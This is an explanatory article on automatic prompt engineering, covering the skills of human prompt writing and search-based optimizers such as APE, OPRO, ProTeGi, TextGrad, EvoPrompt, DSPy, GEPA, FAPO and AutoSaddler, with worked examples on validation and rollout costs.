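# Automatic prompt engineering and human prompt-writing skill

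## What prompts are and what it means to write them automatically

Automatic prompt engineering is the use of software to write, revise or select the instructions that steer a generative AI model, work that people otherwise do by trial and error. A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to an input, called a prompt. The most common generative models are large language models (LLMs), which read and write text. The wording of a prompt can greatly change what an LLM returns, so people who build products on these models spend a lot of time on it. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to automate that work. They have repeatedly asked whether automatic methods replace or supplement human skill at writing prompts, and whether these methods make model outputs more reliable.

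### What a prompt contains

The core of most prompts is an instruction or a question, such as "Tell me five good books to read." *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls this the directive and lists other common parts of a prompt. These include demonstrations, which are solved examples of the task; background information, such as the name and job title to put at the end of an email; an output format, such as comma-separated values; and a style or role ("Pretend you are a shepherd"). The directive can also be implicit. A prompt that reads "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:" contains no instruction, but the task is plainly to translate into Spanish.

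Background information can include the reason for an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide to Claude models, contrasts the instruction "NEVER use ellipses" with a version that explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and will not be able to pronounce ellipses. Anthropic recommends the longer version because the model can generalize from the explanation, presumably to other symbols the engine cannot pronounce.

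A prompt for repeated work is usually a template, fixed text with a slot for the part that changes. *The Prompt Report* gives the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative:", followed by a slot for the tweet. An engineer tries to improve the fixed text. That text has to work for every tweet that will fill the slot, so one good answer is little evidence of its quality.

### The skill of writing one

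Schulhoff and colleagues describe prompt engineering as a loop in which the writer runs a prompt template on a set of inputs, evaluates the results, changes the template and runs it again. Doing this well takes at least four abilities: knowing what one wants, stating it, knowing how the model tends to behave, and judging the output. It helps to distinguish these abilities because a computer might take over some of them but not others.

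Writing a prompt can be hard because people don't always know exactly what they want. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues imagine a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something incomplete. A better request would say that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, and that the toast should last about five minutes, include some humour and end up on the golf course. The user already knew about the retirement, but may not have decided on the length or the humour until something forced the decision. Older software rarely raised this problem. A calculator, for example, offers a fixed set of actions that its designers have already matched to things people intend to do, whereas a language model accepts any request. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that will produce good output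 the "gulf of envisioning". People may not know what task to set, how to instruct the model, or what output to expect. Their argument is theoretical, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge for designers.

People who know what they want can still fail to write it down. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) borrow the term "requirement" from software engineering to mean a statement of how a system should behave, such as "start the response with a tl;dr". Novices leave requirements out of their prompts or write ones that conflict. Ma and colleagues argue that people must still write this part of the prompt, because nobody else can predict what they require, while software can increasingly handle fluency, role-play and structure.

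Knowledge of a model's habits is different in kind, and it goes out of date. Anthropic keeps nine prompting guides for different current Claude models, on top of its general advice. Some older prompts used emphatic wording ("CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...") to make a model use its tools often enough. The same wording can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often, so Anthropic advises writers to tone it down. It also advises them to re-check any technique it measured on one model before applying it to another. Nobody can work out these habits from first principles. People have to find them by trying different prompts, and computers can easily try many variants.

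Judging a prompt's outputs is harder than it looks. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that helps developers grade LLM outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that users new to prompting generalize too much from single failures, and so abandon prompts that might have done well overall.

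*From Prompt Engineering to Epistemic Prompting* (2026), a paper on science education, similarly says that effective prompting requires knowledge of the task, the system and the criteria for a good response. The paper also notes that a learner can get an excellent answer with an elaborate prompt and still be unable to tell whether the answer is valid. A high score for the output is therefore weak evidence of the prompt writer's ability.

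### Prompt-writing as a search problem

To automate the loop, researchers replace the writer's impression of the outputs with a number. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, state the task as a search for the prompt with the highest expected score. With n examples to hand, the search looks for

p* = argmax over p of (1/n) Σᵢ g( f(p, xᵢ), yᵢ )

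Here p is a candidate prompt, xᵢ is the input of the i-th example and yᵢ is the right answer for it. The function f is the task model, which carries out the task; its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The function g is the metric, a rule that turns an output into a score. The prompt p* is the one with the highest average score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, use essentially the same formula for methods that vary the instruction, the demonstrations, the reasoning steps in the prompt, or several of these.

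The simplest metric gives 1 if the output matches the right answer and 0 if it does not. Zhou and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, hoping it would separate bad prompts from slightly less bad ones. When the output has no single right answer, as with an essay or a conversation, developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the output.

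No computer can score every possible prompt, so the methods search selectively. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The procedure starts with one or more candidate prompts, scores them, and uses the results to select some and make new ones. It repeats this for a set number of rounds or until the scores level off. In many recent methods, an LLM called the optimizer model writes the new candidates.

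The formula assumes that somebody has collected the inputs, decided on the right answers and chosen the metric g before the search begins. A person's knowledge of what they want therefore enters through the answers, and their judgement of outputs enters through the metric. Criteria drift is a problem for this set-up because it implies that people cannot fully specify g until they have seen some outputs. The search most directly replaces a person's knowledge of the model's habits, and it does some of the work of putting into words a requirement that the examples already contain.

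### A small example

Suppose a shop wants to send complaints to its staff and let software answer every other message. An employee has labelled each of 40 old messages as a complaint or not. The shop divides them at random into a training set of 12, a validation set of 12 and a test set of 16. It uses the training set to find errors and get ideas, the validation set to choose among candidate prompts, and the test set to measure how well the chosen prompt works.

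Prompt A, the starting prompt, is "Is this message a complaint? Answer yes or no." The task model gets 8 of the 12 training messages right. Three of its four errors are polite reports of real problems ("Sorry to bother you, but the kettle came without a lid"), and the other is a bad-tempered question about opening hours. So the shop's engineer, or an optimizer model given the four errors, writes prompt B, which adds two sentences: "Count any report that something went wrong, however polite. Do not count questions, however rude."

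| | Training (12) | Validation (12) | Test (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 8 (67%) | 8 (67%) | 11 (69%) |
| Prompt B | 11 (92%) | 10 (83%) | 12 (75%) |

Prompt B wins on the validation set, and the shop adopts it. But its lead shrinks from 25 percentage points on the training messages to 17 on the validation messages and 6 on the test messages. The training score overstates B's advantage because B's author wrote it to fix errors on those messages. The validation score is fairer, but the shop also used it to choose B, and the highest of several scores tends to be high partly by luck.

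Luck has a modest effect with two candidates, but with many it can outweigh everything else. If 20 prompts are each right on 75% of messages in the long run, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets 11 or more of the 12 validation messages right is about 97%. The shop would then think it had a prompt with 92% accuracy when the true figure was 75%. A test set that played no part in the search corrects for this, because a prompt's luck on the validation messages doesn't carry over to new ones. Sixteen test messages are still very few, though, and B leads A by only one of them.

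Usage varies between papers, and some researchers let the search score its candidate prompts on the training examples. Either way, the final score must come from examples that no step of the search has used.

### Three activities under one name

People use "automatic prompt engineering" and "prompt optimization" for this kind of search, but also for two activities that involve no scoring. Google Cloud sells a tool that scores prompts and one that doesn't under the same name, the Vertex AI prompt optimizer. The "data-driven" version searches for better prompts by running them on labelled samples and scoring the responses. According to Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer*, it can change the instruction, the demonstrations or both. The "zero-shot" version needs only the user's prompt. According to Google Cloud's *Zero-shot optimizer*, it rewrites prompts that have ambiguous language,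 missing context or irrelevant material. Such a system is better called a prompt rewriter, with "prompt optimizer" reserved for procedures that score candidates on examples.

Other tools write the first draft of a prompt. Anthropic offers a prompt generator for what it calls the "blank page problem." The user describes a task, and Claude drafts a prompt template. The generator is itself a long prompt. According to Anthropic's *Generate better prompts in the developer console*, it contains many task descriptions paired with finished templates, and it encourages Claude to plan a template's structure before writing it.

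An optimizer can detect that a plausible change made the results worse, because the score falls. A rewriter or a generator works from general ideas about good prompts and has no such check, though it spares the user the work of collecting and labelling examples, which most people with a single request would never do. Evidence about one activity is therefore of little use for judging the others, and readers of a finding about "prompt optimizers" need to check which kind the researchers tested. Ma and colleagues, for example, use the term both for a tool that adds role-play and tidies a prompt's structure and for systems that need labelled data.

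### From trigger words to readable text

The early methods produced prompts that a person would not write, or even understand. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used models that fill in a blank in a sentence. To classify a film review as positive or negative, it placed a few "trigger" words between the review and a blank, and looked at which words the model rated most likely for the blank. It found the triggers using the model's gradient, a set of numbers that shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the probability of the right label. At each step it took one trigger position, used the gradient to estimate which words from the whole vocabulary would raise that probability most, ran the model with the best few, and kept the one that worked best.

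The best prompt found for RoBERTa, a language model, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the researchers' handwritten prompt ("this movie was", followed by the blank). For BERT, an older model, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The handwritten prompt was a single attempt based on intuition, and a patient human writer might have done better. Still, the comparison shows that the prompts that work best for a model need not make sense to people.

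Soft prompts are made of trained numbers instead of words. A language model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put extra vectors in front of the input and trained only those, leaving the model frozen. A related method, prefix tuning, adds trained vectors at every layer of the network. For the largest version of the model T5, a five-token soft prompt has 20,480 parameters, compared with the model's 11 billion. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, 100-token soft prompts for this version did as well as retraining the whole model. Soft prompts also beat written prompts by a wide margin. A mid-sized T5 with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger, using a written prompt with a few demonstrations.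 However, the soft prompts were trained on full training sets, which would not have fitted into GPT-3's input.

Researchers moved on mostly because they lacked access to the strongest models' internals, not because of accuracy. Computing gradients requires that access, and companies began to offer their strongest models only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns an output. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues gave this as a reason to search over ordinary language, along with the growing amount of computation that gradients require as models get larger. *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024) also attributes a relative stagnation in soft-prompt research to closed models.

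Soft prompts are also hard to read. Lester and colleagues found that the vocabulary words nearest to their trained vectors formed sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequences as a whole meant little. An engineer cannot check a soft prompt for a mistaken instruction or add a requirement by hand, as they can with a prompt in English. By 2022, language models had become good enough at writing to generate prompts in English. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) uses "gradient" as a metaphor for written criticism of a prompt's errors. Its method needs a starting prompt, some pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and the same access to the model that any paying customer has.

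## How search-based prompt optimizers work

Search-based optimizers use the same basic loop but differ in what the optimizer model is given about earlier attempts when it writes a new prompt. It may be given nothing, a score, or a detailed account of what went wrong.

Search-based optimizers also differ in how much computation they use, which researchers count in rollouts. A rollout is one complete run of the task model, or of the larger system that contains it, on one example. Scoring 20 prompts on 300 examples takes 6,000 rollouts, which is why much of the design effort in these methods goes into dropping bad prompts early.

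### Generating many prompts and ranking them

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to infer an instruction from example inputs and their correct outputs. For the shop that wants to separate complaints from other messages, APE would give the optimizer model a few labelled messages and have it generate instructions that could have produced those labels. APE samples the model many times to get a varied pool of candidates.

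APE then ranks the pool in stages. It scores every candidate on a small part of the training set, scores those above a threshold on a fresh batch of examples, and repeats this until only a few remain. It then scores those few on the whole training set. With 50 candidates and 200 examples, scoring every candidate on every example would take 10,000 rollouts. Scoring all 50 on 20 examples and only 10 of them on the other 180 would take 2,800. But this method can eliminate a good prompt that happens to score badly on the first batch.

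The optimizer model gets no feedback in this procedure. Zhou and colleagues also tried an iterative version, which asks the model for variations on the best-scoring prompts and ranks the results again. The pool improved on average, but the top prompt tended to stay the same, so they made a single round the default. One plausible reason is that the model is asked to reword a prompt without being told what is wrong with it.

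### Showing the optimizer model past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO ("Optimization by PROmpting"), which gives the optimizer model a record of earlier attempts. At each step, the optimizer model reads the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, along with three training examples, and writes a new prompt meant to score higher. It does this eight times per step. The task model then tries the new prompts, and the best join the list. In the shop's case, the optimizer model would see prompt A with a score of 67 and prompt B with 92, and would have to infer from the wording what made B better.

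The list runs from the lowest score to the highest. In tests on two tasks, this order led to better final prompts than the reverse order or a random one, and it did so sooner. Yang and colleagues suspect that the text nearest the end of the input influences the optimizer model most.

Optimizers need to score prompts because a prompt's meaning is a poor guide to how well it works. Yang and colleagues tried three similar instructions with Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%. Combining the two as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." gave 49.4%. This sensitivity to wording makes the search erratic, and writing eight prompts per step makes it more stable.

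OPRO takes a lot of compute. A default run has 200 steps with eight new prompts per step, and on GSM8K each prompt was tested on 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems, or about 260, for a total of roughly 420,000 rollouts. Much of the benefit can come early. In one run, "Let's do the math!" appeared at step 6 with a training accuracy of 78.2%, and a prompt with 80.2% didn't appear until step 107. But nobody can tell at step 6 how much improvement is left. OPRO also picks the winning prompt using the same training sample it has used throughout, so the winner's score on that sample probably overstates its accuracy on new problems.

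### Using written criticism

A score of 67 shows the optimizer model that a prompt is failing, but not how. ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, runs the current prompt on a batch of training examples, collects the errors, and asks a language model what in the prompt could have caused them. For the shop's prompt A, the answer might be that the prompt does not specify whether a polite report of a fault is a complaint. ProTeGi then asks the model to edit the prompt to fix that problem and, in a separate request, to paraphrase the edited prompt in case a different wording works better.

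In the main experiments, each batch had 64 examples. ProTeGi took the errors in groups of four, wrote four criticisms of each group, made one edit per criticism and added two paraphrases of each edit. This produced too many prompts to test, so it kept a random eight from each parent prompt. It carried the best four prompts into the next step, and ran for six steps. Keeping several prompts at each step is called beam search. On each of three tasks, it scored three or four points higher than keeping only the best prompt.

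Choosing the best four of up to 32 candidates is itself a problem of economy, and ProTeGi borrows a solution from the theory of slot machines. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts wants to find the best one with as few pulls as possible. Here each machine is a prompt, and each pull is a test on a few random examples. One of the rules that the researchers tried, known as UCB (for upper confidence bound), always tests next the prompt p with the highest value of

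Q(p) + c √( ln t / N(p) )

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has had, t counts the rounds of testing, and c is a constant that sets how much to favour little-tested prompts. Suppose that c is 0.5 and t is 10. A prompt that averages 0.80 over 40 examples gets a value of 0.92, while one that averages 0.75 over 5 examples gets 1.09. The rule tests the second prompt, because its true quality is less certain and could well be higher. With 12 to 50 tests per candidate, a full ProTeGi run takes very roughly 3,000 to 10,000 rollouts.

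ProTeGi generates criticism of one prompt for one model call, but many systems chain several calls, so that one call's output becomes part of the next one's input. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends written criticism to such chains. It imitates backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks by working backwards from the final error to find how each part contributed to it. TextGrad first prompts a model to describe how the final output should change to get a better evaluation. It then gives the model this criticism and the call that produced the output, and prompts it to describe how the call's input should change. It repeats this step back through the chain until it reaches the prompt. If a piece of text feeds into several later calls, TextGrad collects the criticisms from all of them. Each link in the chain requires one extra call to the optimizer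 model.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticize and edit prompts for the weaker and cheaper GPT-3.5. They ran 12 rounds with three training examples each, and adopted a new prompt only if it raised the score on a validation set. One task was to count the objects in a list. The starting prompt contained only instructions to think step by step and format the answer a certain way. The final prompt had instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities, check that each item was relevant, and double-check the total. A person could have written that prompt after seeing GPT-3.5 miscount a few times, and GPT-4o arrived at it in much the same way.

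Written criticism is a less reliable guide than a numerical gradient, which is calculated and, for a small enough step, reliably points towards improvement. The criticism is a model's opinion about the cause of an error and may be wrong, so ProTeGi and TextGrad both test their edits on examples before relying on them.

### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and breed new ones from it. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a mix of prompts written by people and prompts generated by a language model. The human prompts bring in existing knowledge, and the generated ones add variety.

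One version of EvoPrompt is a genetic algorithm. It picks two parent prompts at random, each with a probability proportional to its score. If three prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. A language model then combines the parents into one new prompt (crossover) and changes some of its wording (mutation). In each round, a population of N prompts produces N new ones, and the best N of all 2N survive. When scores are close together, as they often are after a few rounds, every prompt has nearly the same chance of becoming a parent, so the algorithm favors better prompts mainly when it selects which ones survive.

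The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm designed for lists of numbers. That algorithm makes a new candidate y from three existing ones with the formula y = a + F(b − c), where F is a scaling factor. Sentences can't be subtracted, so Guo and colleagues have a language model do something similar. The model finds the parts in which two random prompts differ, alters those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far. It then mixes the result with another prompt from the population, and the new prompt replaces that one if it scores higher. The reasoning is that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps, so the search should keep it and change the rest.

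In both versions, the model that writes the new prompts is never shown the errors that earlier prompts produced. This makes the method easy to apply to tasks such as summarizing, where an output can be better or worse without being plainly wrong. It also means that most mutations are guesses, and each has to be run on the whole development set, the examples used for scoring. A population of 10 over 10 rounds with 200 examples would need 22,000 rollouts.

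*Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves both the prompts and the instructions that tell the model how to mutate them. Like the other methods here, however, it does not change the metric used to evaluate prompts.

### DSPy and programs made of several calls

DSPy is a programming framework for systems that make several calls to language models. Developers declare the inputs and outputs of each call, or module, instead of writing prompts in the ordinary sense. They also write ordinary code to connect the modules and supply a metric and some examples. DSPy generates a basic prompt for each module, and one of its optimizers then improves these prompts. Its creators call this compiling, by analogy with compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run.

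Suppose a program answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. It searches with the original question, summarizes what it finds, writes a second search query, and finally answers. The prompt for the second query might start as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." If the final answer is wrong, any of the modules could be at fault. The examples usually contain only questions and final answers, so they don't show what a good second query looks like.

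One DSPy optimizer gets around this by bootstrapping demonstrations. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it, the optimizer runs the program on training examples and keeps the runs whose outputs pass the metric. The recorded inputs and outputs, including any reasoning, become candidate demonstrations for the prompts. The optimizer then tries random subsets of them and keeps the best subset. In their tests, it compared 10 candidate programs with up to eight demonstrations each. The method takes little compute and doesn't need an optimizer model to write anything. But a program can reach the right answer through a bad search query or faulty reasoning, and the bad step then becomes a demonstration.

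MIPROv2, another DSPy optimizer, chooses instructions and demonstrations together. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main comparison and describes its heaviest setting, which prepares 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of bootstrapped demonstrations for each module. That makes 324 combinations for one module and about 105,000 for a program with two, far too many to test. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of which choices go with high scores. It starts by treating all candidates as equally promising, then updates the model after each test and favours instructions and demonstrations that have appeared more often in good combinations than in bad ones. In the paper's experiments, this took between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts per task.

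MIPROv2 learns only from scores, while SIMBA, a later DSPy optimizer, also uses the runs that produced them. SIMBA runs the program several times on small batches and picks examples whose scores vary a lot between runs. Since the program can evidently succeed on these examples, SIMBA either adds a successful run as a demonstration or has a model compare good and bad runs and write a rule for future runs.

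### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines ideas from most of the methods described so far. It works on programs with several modules and keeps a population of candidates. Agrawal and colleagues note that each run of a language-model system produces a lot of text, such as the model's reasoning, its search queries and any error messages. Most optimizers reduce this text to one number, but GEPA gives it to a language model, which the paper calls the reflection model, and asks it to work out what to change.

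A candidate in GEPA is a complete set of prompts, one for each module. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Score the starting candidate on every example in the validation set.
2. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates.
3. Choose one module, taking them in turn.
4. Run the parent on three random training examples, and record the text of each run, its score and any written feedback.
5. Show the reflection model the module's current prompt and these records, and have it write a new prompt.
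6. Run the new version on the same three examples. If its average score is no higher than the parent's, discard it.
7. Otherwise score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
8. Go back to step 2 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

Three examples make a weak test. If a new prompt is no better than its parent, and each gets 60% of examples right independently, the new one will still score higher about a third of the time. The new prompt also has an unfair advantage, because the reflection model wrote it after seeing those three examples. But step 6 only has to save rollouts. It uses six, counting the parent's, and avoids scoring obvious failures on the full validation set, which had 300 examples on some tasks. With a budget of about 6,900 rollouts, as on one of these tasks, GEPA could score at most 22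 candidates in full.

The code that computes the metric also produces the written feedback in step 4. When the task is to write software, the feedback can be the compiler's error message. In the Wikipedia program, it is a list of the relevant articles that the program has not yet found. If human graders have explained their ratings, GEPA can pass those explanations to the reflection model too. Someone has to decide what the code should report besides a number, so people who know the task well can directly influence the search for better prompts.

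Agrawal and colleagues ask the reflection model to put into the prompt any "niche and domain specific factual information" it can find, because the task model may not have it later. They also ask it to include any general strategy that worked. The prompt for the second search query grew from the single line quoted above to more than a page. The final version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, tells the model to look for what is still missing, and warns against paraphrasing the original question. In its example, the first summary has the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

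That example presumably comes from a training question. The prompt now contains knowledge about the task that an engineer can read and correct. But a reflection model that is given three examples at a time can easily write a rule that holds only for those three. GEPA uses the validation set to catch such mistakes.

### How GEPA chooses parents

The most unusual part of GEPA is step 2. The obvious policy would be to edit the best candidate every time. GEPA instead looks at which candidates lead on each validation example. Suppose that the pool holds three prompts and there are three examples:

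| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Prompt C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Prompt A has the top score on examples 1 and 3, and prompt B has it on example 2. Prompt C has the best average but doesn't have the top score on any example, so GEPA won't use it as a parent. GEPA picks between A and B at random, weighted by the number of examples on which each leads, so A has a two-thirds chance and B has one third. C stays in the pool, and GEPA would return it if the budget ran out now, because it chooses the final prompt by average score.

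GEPA also has a rule for ties. Suppose a prompt D scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. It ties with A for the best score on example 1, but A scores higher on the other two. In optimization terms, A dominates D, so GEPA drops D as a parent. The remaining candidates are called the Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

This policy might help because A and B each score higher than C on at least one example. Some instruction in A raises example 1 to 0.9, while C may be a compromise that handles every example passably. If the reflection model starts from A and finds a way to handle cases like example 2, the new prompt could score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for an average of 0.77. Editing C might produce the same result, but C lacks whatever makes A and B good at their best examples. The search may not combine the two strengths, because the reflection model is given A's prompt and A's failures but not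 B's solution.

Always editing the best candidate can also waste rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues show a search that found one improvement immediately, then used all its remaining rollouts trying and failing to improve it further. They compared the policies on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best candidate and 5.1 for a beam search. The gap is large, but they ran only one search per task and policy, and prompt searches vary a lot from run to run.

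The rule works differently when the metric gives only 0 or 1, because any candidate that gets an example right ties for the lead on it. A candidate drops out only if another gets all the same examples right and at least one more. Of those that remain, candidates with more right answers are more likely to be selected. In the table, C drops out because it is second-best on every example, which can't happen with right-or-wrong scoring. With fractional scores, there is also some risk that a prompt leads on a single example by luck, and GEPA would then use rollouts on its descendants.

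GEPA has an optional step, Merge, that combines two candidates descended from the same ancestor if they have improvements in different modules. It takes the better version of each module. Merge can't blend two prompts for the same module, so it has no use in a program with only one module. It raised the average score with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues think they used it at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B.

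### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and gradually shifts towards whatever scored higher. With language models, this usually means changing the model's weights, not the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with one such method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO runs the system several times on the same example, 12 in their main experiments, and makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts, or runs, per task. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 and scored higher on five of the six tasks. They attribute this to a paragraph about what went wrong containing more information than a number.

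Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to write prompts. RLPrompt (2022) trains a small network to produce a prompt one token at a time, with the task model's performance as the reward. TEMPERA (2023) trains a model to edit an existing prompt by adding, deleting, swapping or paraphrasing phrases. Guo and colleagues point out that both methods need the task model's output probabilities, which companies may not reveal through an API. PRewrite (2024) uses rewards to train the optimizer model to improve a starting prompt.

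Training the prompt writer makes most sense if it will write many prompts, because its weights retain what it learns. For a single task, an untrained but capable model that can read the errors starts with an advantage. In the ProTeGi paper's tests on four classification tasks, a reinforcement-learning method that edits phrases barely improved on the starting prompt in two of them. The paper was comparing a rival with its own method, but the result is plausible because swapping phrases will rarely produce a rule about polite complaints.

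### Tuning whole agent set-ups

By 2026, much of this research had moved from prompts to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as search engines or code editors. The software around the model, called the harness, includes the prompts, the tools and the code that determines the next step. An agent may fail because a tool returns incomplete results, and rewording the prompt won't fix that.

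*FAPO* ("Fully Automated Prompt Optimization"; Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the whole optimization process. The system runs a chain of model calls on the training examples and saves the output of every step. One agent then sorts the failures by the step that caused them and judges whether a better prompt could fix them. Another proposes a change, and a third checks that the change stays within the rules, doesn't leak answers and doesn't tamper with the scoring. FAPO tries new prompts first. It changes the chain's structure or settings, such as the number of documents to retrieve, only if prompt changes have stopped helping and the failures point to a bottleneck elsewhere.

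For example, in a run on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, FAPO found 13 training cases where the answer was right but too wordy, 8 where the model declined to answer, and 17 where the answer was wrong. An instruction to be brief raised validation accuracy from 39% to 66%, and a rule that the model must always answer raised it to 70%. Much of this gain came from telling the model what form of answer the metric would accept. FAPO then attributed most of the remaining errors to the search step, where more prompt changes were unlikely to help.

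Kassianik and colleagues report that FAPO scored higher than GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, but GEPA could edit only prompts. On two of the six benchmarks, FAPO also changed the chain, such as by adding rounds of search or writing code that forces an answer into the required format. Its average lead over GEPA was 34 points on those two benchmarks and about 4 points in the 12 comparisons where it changed only prompts. When structural changes were possible, results also varied widely between repeated runs, because some runs found the decisive change and others did not. Another reason for caution is that Kassianik and colleagues wrongly describe GEPA as using MIPROv2's search procedure, although they say they ran the original GEPA code with a newer reflection model.

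*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as a program to debug. It runs an agent on a small batch of tasks. A second agent reads the records of the failures and the harness's code, considers possible causes and writes a patch, which can change a prompt, a tool or the control code. If the patch helps on the same batch, AutoSaddler also tests it on a validation set. It then records which tasks the patch fixed, which it broke and what lessons follow, and uses this history to build the next version of the harness.

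When Park and colleagues removed the rules about what kinds of patch to try and when, 91.5% of the patching agent's patches changed only wording, such as prompts, tool descriptions and reminders. Code changes fixed about as many failures as text changes did (55% against 58%) but broke fewer tasks that had worked before (8% against 17%), probably because a new sentence in a prompt can affect everything an agent does, while a repaired tool matters only when the agent uses it.

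Another AutoSaddler experiment shows how much the results depend on validation. On GAIA2, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone, the original harness succeeded 53.0% of the time and AutoSaddler's version 62.0%. Without the validation set and patch review, the success rate was 50.6%, slightly below the original. In one case, the version without these checks added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary messaging tool. This helped on the current batch of tasks but disrupted many unrelated ones. The full system made a similar mistake early on, but its checks caught it.

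AutoSaddler gained 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0 percentage points over the original harnesses on its three benchmarks. It used about 1,000 rollouts on GAIA2, while GEPA used about 2,800. Park and colleagues ran each search only once for the main results, and a second AutoSaddler search on GAIA2 reached 58.6%. Because one agent rollout can take dozens of steps, later work tries to learn more from each rollout. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), for example, repeatedly chooses between returning to tasks that exposed a known weakness and trying new ones that might reveal others.

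### The methods side by side

The rollout figures below come from different tasks and exclude the optimizer model's compute, so only large differences are meaningful. A single rollout may be a one-word answer in ProTeGi but a long series of actions in AutoSaddler.

| Method | What it edits | Feedback it needs | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Instruction | Scores, for ranking only | Candidates × examples, less early eliminations |
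| OPRO | Instruction | Scores of past prompts | About 420,000 for a full run on GSM8K |
| ProTeGi | Instruction | Errors, with written criticism | Roughly 3,000–10,000 |
| TextGrad | Any text in a chain of calls | Written criticism, plus validation scores | About 1,200 on object counting |
| EvoPrompt | Instruction | Scores | Population × (rounds + 1) × examples |
| DSPy bootstrapping | Demonstrations | Pass or fail on each run | 10 candidate programs × examples, plus the runs that supply demonstrations |
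| MIPROv2 | Instructions and demonstrations | Scores | 2,270–6,926 |
| GEPA | Instructions for each module | Scores, records of runs, written feedback | 1,839–7,051 |
| GRPO | Model weights | Scores | 24,000 |
| FAPO | Prompts, then settings and structure | Scores and the output of every step | Up to 50 variants × examples |
| AutoSaddler | Prompts, tools and control code | Scores, records of runs, the harness's code | About 1,000 on GAIA2 |

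## How systems rewrite a user's prompt without scored examples

Someone who wants one picture of a rabbit has no labelled examples to guide a search for a better prompt, so a prompt rewriter has to work from the request alone. Some rewriters learn from scores during training, but those scores reflect what people like on average, not what this user wants. Prompt generators also lack information about the individual user's preferences.

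### Learning from expert prompts

Rewriting caught on early in image generation, because the image models of 2022 often made dull pictures from plain descriptions. Experienced users of the image model Stable Diffusion learned to add strings of keywords, as in "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". (Pixiv is a website where artists post their work.) *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Promptist, a rewriter that adds such keywords automatically.

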